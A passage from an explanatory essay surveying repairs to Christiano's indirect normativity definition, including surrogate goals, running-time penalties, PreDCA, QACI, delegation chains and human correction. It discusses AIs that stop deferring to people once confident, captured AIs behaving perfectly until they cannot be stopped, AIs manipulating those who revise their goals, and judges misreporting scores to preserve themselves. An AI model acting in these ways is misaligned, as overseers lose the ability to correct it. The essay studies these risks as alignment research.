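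(5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2.

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the players' incentives, so a player who would have dared in the original game has just as much reason to write "dare". Whatever the two players would have done in the original game, neither is worse off, and usually at least one is better off.

The argument makes three assumptions. Players never choose an option if another is strictly better for them whatever the others do. They play two games the same way if the games differ only in the labels of the options and the scale of the payoffs. And they can make joint, binding commitments before they start. Sauerberg and Oesterheld then ask how much more the players could achieve with extra powers. If they can pay each other, safe improvements may exist even in games with no unused options. If they can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends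 on what they write, safe improvements exist in essentially every game except those in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Even the power to destroy some of their own payoffs helps in certain games, because it lets them reach exactly the payoffs they need to preserve the strategic situation. In randomly generated games, these powers, especially payments, produced safe improvements considerably more often than earlier methods did.

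In related work, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines how people can tell that one game is a safe improvement on another without first deciding how either would be played.

### Would each side agree?

Some parties may refuse to join an arrangement even if it would benefit everyone. An agent may fear that if it agrees to soften the consequences of conflict, its opponent will demand more, as people with insurance may take greater risks. The two sides may also insist on different safe improvements and end up bargaining over which to adopt.

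*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) approaches this through agents that act by choosing programs. If the original programs would have clashed and both sides use programs that allow "renegotiation", the programs move to an outcome that is better for both sides. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, under certain conditions each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other side's demands.

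The conditions are demanding. Agents must commit independently of each other, although the Center reports unpublished work suggesting that this may not be essential. They must not expect opponents who stay out of the arrangement to bargain harder against those who join. They must also be able to verify exactly how the other side's program would have responded to programs it never met. The deliberators could check a threatener's program this way, but the threatener would have to verify the outcome of a human deliberation that could last almost any length of time.

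It is also unclear what each side should require of the other. A weak condition is that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part. A stricter one is that it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its opponent would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that no safe improvement was available, meets only the weak condition. If the stricter condition matters, surrogate goals probably have to come before any other bargaining commitment, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose. A hasty promise by H in the early years could then rule out surrogate goals for good.

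Even if all of this worked, it would solve only part of the problem that X raises. Most of this research aims to reduce the harm when bargaining fails, and it deliberately leaves each side's bargaining power as it was, including a blackmailer's. In the threat game, the surrogate goal removed the loss from punishment, but the deliberators still obeyed three times in ten, and each time the outer AI would have served the threatener. A guarantee that they will do no worse than if they had conceded everything helps little when the threatener demands control of the world. To keep the threatener from controlling U, they would still need to refuse. A surrogate goal might then spare the victims of some threateners who were not deterred by the refusal.

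## Changes to the definition that close some openings

A surrogate goal leaves Christiano's 2012 definition unchanged and changes only what a threatener can do to the deliberators. Other repairs change the definition or the AI that has to follow it. Most of them deal fairly well with one kind of attack but do little about the rest, and several introduce new weaknesses.

### Charging for running time

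The simulators' plan depends on the universal prior ignoring running time. A simple repair gives each program the score

length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

and selects the program with the lowest score. Doubling the running time then costs as much as adding one bit.

In the earlier example, the honest model of the volunteer's brain took 1,000 bits and the simulators' program took 950. Suppose the honest model reproduces the record in 2^60 steps, while the simulators' program needs 2^140 because it has to compute a universe until life evolves there and studies ours. The scores are 1,000 + 60 = 1,060 and 950 + 140 = 1,090, so the honest model now wins. It would still barely win if the simulators made their program a billion times faster. The penalty also works against descendants who reuse the volunteer's record, since their program has to compute our whole universe too.

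The simulators may find short cuts. In an online discussion of such penalties, one participant imagined a small world with random events, whose inhabitants recognise where their world's output comes from. They use the randomness to pick which predictions to send there, instead of working through every possibility. Another participant doubted that this would get them far, because to take over a richer world they would have to work out its physics, chemistry and biology with much less computing power than it has. Designers could make this harder still by choosing a programming language in which simulating a program always takes longer than running it directly, so that every simulation adds to the score.

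The penalty applies to true descriptions as well as hostile ones. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* called our universe "insanely compute inefficient" and warned that a limit on running time would usually exclude it. If a program that computes our universe takes 700 bits and 2^420 steps, its score is 1,120, which is worse than even the simulators' score. This is acceptable in Christiano's definition because the designers wanted a model of a brain, not of the cosmos. It would be a bigger problem for an AI that used the same penalty for its own beliefs. The AI would find it hard to believe in distant galaxies, since they take many steps to compute and barely affect anything it sees.

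A defender of time limits replied that he only wanted a predictor that works, and that most of science outside particle physics consists of approximations that are easy to compute. His critic answered that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, not that of the approximations they use to apply it. If the programs in the search are not meant to describe reality, nobody knows how they will behave in new situations or whether they have goals of their own. The critic expected such a search to find a more efficient reasoner with a better prior. The defender thought this unlikely, because a reasoner that has to find a program and then run it is almost never the shortest way to write that program. But a reasoner can be much shorter than a description of a moderately complicated world, and neither could show which effect is larger.

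A time penalty may also favour crude imitations of the volunteer. An imitator that takes 1,020 bits, including patches for its mistakes, and runs in 2^35 steps scores 1,055, which beats the honest model's 1,060. A longer record helps because the imitator needs more patches as the record grows, while doubling the record adds only about one bit to each program's time penalty. This repair doesn't affect what happens after the search has found H.

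### Starting from a better prior

Christiano later came to think that the basic mistake was to use the wrong prior in the first place. The guarantee that the universal prior eventually predicts well still allows it a fixed handicap. If P is the universal prior and Q is a computable rival, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

P(x) > c × Q(x).

If c is 2^−100, P's total loss can exceed Q's by at most 100 bits. That excess is trivial across a trillion predictions but enormous if only one of them matters.

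An intelligent agent can improve on the universal prior before it sees any data by ignoring the vast majority of programs, in which it does not exist or its choices do not matter. An agent inside the universal prior that reasons this way will predict better than the prior itself, which is how it takes over. Christiano proposed giving the original system the better prior, so that no agent inside it has an advantage. In the earlier table, the honest pointer to the volunteer took 550 bits and the simulators' took 500. If building in the assumption that the data come from somebody who makes decisions saved 60 bits on the honest pointer and none on the simulators', the honest program would take 940 bits in total and beat the simulators' 950.

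He hoped a machine could learn such a prior from people, for instance from their judgements of which explanations are plausible. He had considered many ways of keeping a bad prior and guarding against its consequences. He thought these would always be a struggle, because a system whose parts reason better than the whole is unstable. He did not know how serious the problem was in practice, and thought a learned prior was plausible enough to try first.

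A commenter doubted that even an ideal prior would help. The laws of physics may be simple, but specifying our location in a vast and apparently empty universe still takes many bits, and agents elsewhere could still provide a shorter way to do it. It is also unclear how an ideal prior should treat simulations. Christiano thought that most people like us are probably simulated if everyone counts equally, but that the answer is unclear under a more realistic weighting. A prior that copied people's judgements would inherit that uncertainty.

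*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* mentions a more drastic option, an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses. Building one would require "metacosmology", Kosoy's term for knowledge of what potential simulators are like, and she expects it to be very difficult. Either kind of prior would also make Christiano's definition much less precise. The universal prior takes a few lines to write down, whereas a prior learned from people is a large and untidy object that its authors would have to trust without being able to read.

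### Finding the user by causes

Kosoy's own proposal identifies people by their causal role, without using the volunteer's record. It relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she developed with Alexander Appel and discussed in an interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability assignments instead of one, and judges each action by its lowest expected value across the set. Suppose a farmer knows only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent. Sowing is worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, so its lowest expected value is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Storing the seed is worth 4 whatever happens, so the farmer stores it.

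In the physicalist part of the theory, described in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, each hypothesis covers computations as well as physical states. An operation called the bridge transform determines which computations the universe runs, and the agent can then look for itself among them. The agent doesn't need a separate rule linking the world to its own observations, so simulators can't gain an advantage by offering a shorter one.

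Kosoy built PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, on this theory. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI goes through four steps:

1. It finds its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. Formally, an agent is a precursor if there is some policy such that, had the agent followed it, the AI's code would never have run.
2. If any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis.
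3. Otherwise, it decides which precursors are human.
4. It works out what those people's utility functions are and pursues a combination of them.

An engineer who could have deleted the code is a precursor, but a stranger on another continent usually isn't. If the AI is running in a simulation, whoever runs the simulation could have chosen not to, so they are a precursor too. The second step then removes the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy also suggests identifying the user as the precursor with the tightest causal links to the AI, since the user sees nearly every symbol the AI displays and the user's actions soon affect what the AI observes.

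PreDCA has no deliberators to corrupt or threaten. The AI also gains nothing by changing what people want, because only people as they were before it changed them count as precursors. But the AI must infer people's values from what they do, including their mistakes. In an earlier exchange about this kind of inference, Christiano objected that people do not have one fixed set of preferences. They consist of many processes with different goals, and their preferences conflict and change over time. Until these processes reach a sensible compromise, there is no utility function for an observer to find, and working out the compromise they would eventually reach would reintroduce deliberation. His correspondent answered that people regard some of their own choices as stupid, which makes sense only if they were trying to do something.

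Kosoy herself lists several weaknesses of PreDCA. The definition of a precursor may have serious holes. For instance, the test fails if a hypothesis makes it certain that the engineer builds the AI, because supposing that she doesn't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also considering vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether the engineer builds it. An agent that exists only if the AI follows a certain policy also goes undetected. Finally, Kosoy had no concrete plan for a classifier that reliably tells humans from hostile simulators, and she thought developing one would need input from outside computer science.

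She has since suggested that PreDCA might work without the classifier. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI forever must also contain a detailed copy of the user, so the user has as much reason as the AI to believe in it. If so, the two would come to agree about the world, and the AI would keep serving the user. This would rule out the case of the summoned being and the milkmaid. Nobody has proved the theorem this argument needs. The theorem might hold only for agents with similar utility functions, in which case the argument would assume what it is supposed to establish. A coarse copy of the user might also be enough for simulators to fool the AI.

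In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which sets out the underlying theory, Kosoy says the strongest objection to the theory is its monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. People do have such preferences, since most would rather a mind in agony did not exist. She wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. Work on the theory continues. ALTER (2025), the Israeli organisation that used to host Kosoy's research team, reported that the team had become a separate organisation with new support.

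### Changing the question and keeping the person

Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI, keeps a person who answers questions, but replaces the brain model and the infinite computer with a short stretch of real history. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* expands the name as "question-answer counterfactual interval". Before anyone starts the AI, a user saves a large block of data, the question, on an ordinary computer. After some interval, the user saves another block of the same length, the answer. The definition then refers to the answer the user would have saved if the first block had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions.

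One interval is too short for moral philosophy, but Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, treat the answer as a piece of mathematics and give it access to everything used to locate the question. The user can therefore split a long deliberation into a network of short ones by writing a program that puts further questions to the same user in other counterfactual intervals. Each interval starts with the same rested person in the same room.

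The hard part is to say in mathematics where the two blocks are. The definition considers every possible universe, weighted by simplicity, and every pair of programs that can take the block out of a state of the world and put a different one in its place. A pair counts for more if it is simple and runs quickly, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the real one. In one measure of simplicity that Leake and Persson offer, a program of L bits that produces its output after n steps has a weight of

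1 / (2^L × (n + 1))².

Squaring doubles the score of every program, so the honest model's lead of 30 bits in the earlier example would become 60.

Two further details are meant to keep out forgeries. If the block appears at several moments, the definition uses the one closest to the start of its search, so that making copies later achieves nothing. The answer must also carry a signature, a string of 2^31 bits (about 268 megabytes) calculated from the answer and the question by a deliberately slow method. A program that reads the world should be unable to do this calculation, and so should be unable to produce an answer that nobody wrote. A commenter complained that the signature seemed to have no purpose, and its designers admit that they have not yet formally specified this requirement.

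Christiano's search makes one program H and ignores all the others, whereas QACI combines the scores from every location it finds. This limits what a hostile minority can do, but simple averaging has a flaw. If honest locations have 90 per cent of the weight and score two plans at 0.60 and 0.55, and hostile ones score them at 0 and 1, the averages are

- 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54 for the plan that people prefer, and
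- 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.595 for the plan that the hostile minority prefers.

Under an average, a minority of scoring functions can outweigh the majority by assigning more extreme scores. Leake and Persson suggest that a bargaining rule might replace the average, so that scoring functions would have less power to threaten each other, but they mark this as undecided.

The AI in this plan returns one action and stops. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, expects that action to build and launch a better AI. The program that defines the scores takes no input, so Leake concludes that the AI cannot steer the program's true result. The AI cannot influence that result physically, but an updateless AI could still adopt a policy because it expects the user to predict that policy, as with Christiano's number. Shorter intervals make such predictions harder for the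 user, but not for a powerful program that the user's answers eventually lead to.

*QACI the problem of blob location* distinguishes two ways to find the wrong block. In an innocent error, inserting a new question produces garbage. In an adversarial one, remote aliens, or the AI itself, fill as much of the universe as they can with fake questions and answers designed to be easy to find. The remedy is to accept only intervals that come before the first instance of the AI. In the formal version, the designers record a second set of data after the question and before launching the AI, and this data must lie in the question's future. But "first" must mean first in the right universe, and simulators who reproduce the whole sequence of events satisfy the rule as well as the real designers do.

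The user also has a smaller version of H's problem, because if the real question was random data, a user who opens the file and reads a request in English knows immediately that the situation is hypothetical. But the user is in a familiar room with other people nearby, and has to stay sensible for only one interval instead of a thousand years.

### Delegating in short steps

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to honestly reveal what it knows. The report includes a new version of indirect normativity. When asked why he had abandoned the 2012 version, Christiano said his main reason was that an AI might become able to gain power before it could reason about such an abstract definition, which was the point of the hash objection. A lesser reason was that the hypothetical people in the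 2012 version live so differently from real people that they might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

The new definition uses only questions that a dangerous AI should find easy. They concern how people will respond to ordinary situations and what will happen in the future, which any AI that wants power has to predict anyway. A person today hands the decision to somebody slightly better placed to make it, perhaps themselves tomorrow, after a night's sleep and a talk with a friend. That person does the same, and so on. Everyone in the chain lives in a world like ours, but with an AI to protect them, and nobody gets an infinite computer. If they decide it is wise, they can still ask a machine to predict what hypothetical people would say.

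Ideally, no one in the chain could tell that they were part of a definition. They would say what they wanted from their own future, much as they would tell their AI what to do next. This removes the shock of learning that one is hypothetical and H's lonely first decades. It also removes the search for the shortest program, though simulators could still mislead the AI in its own predictions about people.

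The questioner doubted that the predictions would be as easy as Christiano hoped, because a chain of delegation may lead to a person in a strange and improbable future, and an AI can gain power without knowing anything about such people. Christiano replied that he wanted the chain to stay close to people who would really exist, partly because he was "scared about very alien humans". The questioner also wondered how anyone could get the last person's opinion on what to do today, since that person is busy with their own life. Copying them into a virtual room and explaining the situation would once again make them aware of being hypothetical.

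Christiano acknowledged a more awkward problem. Sometimes the last people discover that their AI failed, early on, to gather the resources it needed to help them. The definition should then lower that future's score, so that the real AI chooses a different one. But the people in it may understand that a bad report means they will never exist. If one future deserves a score of 0.8 and another 0.5, but the inhabitants of each report 0.9 to protect themselves, the AI has no reason to prefer the better future or to do the early work that would bring it about. The people could judge more accurately if they knew how well the AI had done elsewhere, but that would undo the separation between the judges and the AI's actions that keeps the AI from gaining by manipulating them. Christiano did not think the strong form of the plan could work, though he believed that many rival ways of defining values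 had the same problem and only seemed to avoid it because they were vague.

### An AI that does not think about distant minds

Several attacks work only if an AI thinks about its attacker. In Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, Yudkowsky suggests building the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all. This is meant to protect it from blackmail and from the belief that simulators are its programmers. He also warns that an AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail may create a working copy that escapes, and that modelling an alien civilisation may create conscious beings and make them suffer.

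The proposal to keep an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences applies to an AI that carries out limited tasks rather than running the world on its own judgement, because no known task of that sort requires such thoughts. A threat cannot influence an AI that never considers it. But a clever AI comes across the subject naturally, for instance if it asks why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. Designers would have to stop it from pursuing a question that is useful to it, and continue to do so as its abilities grow.

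One critic on the page thought the concern was far-fetched, because speculating about aliens would be a good way for an AI to become more capable only if AI development on Earth were extremely slow. The critic added that an AI with that much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, so it would need a sound idea of which thoughts it could handle safely, whatever their subject. The critic also feared that warnings like this would make AI safety sound crazy. The reply was that a powerful AI may deliberately use only a fraction of its abilities because its goals are limited. A hostile mind inside it would have less computing power but no such restraint, so it could still be dangerous.

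The rule fits Christiano's scheme badly. H and T together amount to a distant mind with unlimited computing power, and the outer AI is supposed to think about almost nothing else. An exception for the deliberators would also let the AI think about anyone they might be thinking about, including threateners. Nor would the rule help with the search for H, because the shortest program is the same whether or not the AI knows who wrote it. The rule is more useful for an AI whose goal refers to "the programmers".

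People who study possible simulators to defend against them run a similar risk. Kosoy thinks such research could be useful, but that researchers would first need to commit not to give in to blackmail from anyone they discovered.

### Leaving decision theory until later

Arbital's essay on indirect decision theory would leave the choice of theory to deliberators who score actions instead of worlds. The essay admits that this looks like a cheat. The AI still has to predict the results of its actions somehow, but its designers no longer risk permanently committing it to a mistaken account of what "the result of an action" means. The essay also argues that judging today's actions takes less wisdom than judging how the whole future should go, so deliberators fit to judge the future will also be fit to judge actions.

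Until it knows their answer, the AI is supposed to "behave sensibly in the interim". Threats test that phrase severely, because they may arrive on the first day. Suppose someone threatens the AI unless it changes its own goal. The AI gives 70 per cent probability to the deliberators approving of refusal, in which case they would score refusing at 0.8 and obeying at 0.2. Otherwise, it thinks they would score refusing at 0.1 and obeying at 0.6. The expected scores are

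- 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 for refusing, and
- 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 for obeying.

The AI refuses without having solved decision theory. With these scores, it keeps refusing as long as it assigns a probability above about 0.45 to the deliberators favouring refusal. A threatener may therefore gain more by sending clever arguments for obeying than by making the threat worse.

An AI may learn what the deliberators would say too late to act on it. Suppose it reasons causally at first and would switch to an updateless theory after ten years of study. Threateners who predicted its early behaviour will have made their demands in the meantime, and if the AI has given up its goal in response, it will never make the switch. Designers could forbid it to change its goal, or to make any other permanent concession, until it is confident of what the deliberators would say. This would protect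 the goal, but not resources that the AI could hand over a little at a time. It also has a modest drawback, since the AI would suffer any punishments from opponents that have committed in advance to carrying them out.

The essay raises a different doubt. A superintelligent AI probably won't list its possible actions and score each one, because it also has to decide what to think about and how to organise its own parts. Maximising the value of worlds might be a useful principle for coordinating such a system, but it is unclear whether maximising the score of actions would work as well. The essay's author considered this the best remaining reason to study decision theory now, though he was not convinced that delegation would fail. In any case, deliberators who give in to a threat may also approve a decision theory that tells the AI to give in.

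### Keeping the goal open to correction

None of these repairs is certain to work, so designers might prefer an AI that lets people stop it and change its goal. If a definition turned out to refer to simulators, or if the deliberators went mad, people would see the AI doing something horrible and intervene. Unlike any change to the definition, this covers failures that nobody has thought of.

An AI that is unsure of its goal has some reason to allow this. In the earlier example, draining the marsh had an 80 per cent chance of being worth 5 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −100, which averages −16. If people would stop the AI whenever the plan was bad, asking them first is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. Suppose the AI then becomes 99.9 per cent sure that the plan is good, and that people wrongly reject one good plan in twenty. Acting alone is now worth 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 100 = 4.895, while asking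 is worth 0.999 × 0.95 × 5 = 4.745, so the AI stops asking. Kosoy counts this as a weakness of PreDCA, because once the AI is confident that it has identified its users, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions require. She suggests that better tools for inspecting what an AI is thinking would reduce the danger.

An AI that correctly concludes that H is a simulator's program is in the same position, except that its confidence now works against everybody on Earth. Its willingness to accept correction must therefore come from its design, not from the number the deliberators return. Otherwise, whoever captures the definition can also cancel the safeguard. This partly departs from Christiano's idea, in which the AI pursues only U, and it is hard to combine two sources of authority in one agent. QACI goes further in the other direction, since its AI acts once and then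 stops, leaving its makers to correct whatever it has built.

Correction is also much better at catching blunders than at catching opponents. People would notice an AI that was clumsily filling the reservoir with paperclips. But simulators who had won control of U would return a high number only if the AI behaved perfectly until people could no longer stop it. Armstrong's work on learning showed that if people can revise a goal while the AI is running, the AI may gain by influencing the revision. The people who can make these revisions also become targets for anyone with a threat or a persuasive argument, and they have had no more time to prepare than anyone else.

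The table sets each repair against the four routes by which adversarial content can enter.

| Repair | Control of what the definition picks out | Corrupted deliberation | The AI's influence on its own goal | Threats from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running-time penalty | Makes long simulations costly; may favour crude models | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Learned prior | Removes the simulators' advantage if the prior is good enough | No effect | No effect | No effect |
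| PreDCA | Discards hypotheses with hostile precursors, if the AI can recognise them | No deliberation, but the AI must tell people's mistakes from their values | Ignores changes the AI makes to people | No deliberators to threaten; the AI is still exposed |
| QACI | Prefers early matches; full simulations may still pass | Short intervals in ordinary surroundings | Blocks physical influence but not acausal influence | A bargaining rule might help |
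| Delegation in short steps | No search for a program; relies on the AI's own predictions | People stay close to real ones, but may protect their own existence | Separates the judges from the AI's actions | The judges have no infinite computer for modelling threateners |
| Not modelling distant minds | Protects the AI's beliefs but not a fixed definition | No effect inside T | Would also stop the AI reasoning about the deliberators | Strong while the AI obeys the rule |
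| Delegated decision theory | No effect | Gives the deliberators one more question to get wrong | No effect | Helps only if the AI refuses threats in the meantime |
| Human correction | Catches visible failures | Catches visible failures | Gives the AI a reason to manipulate people | Makes the people in charge into targets |
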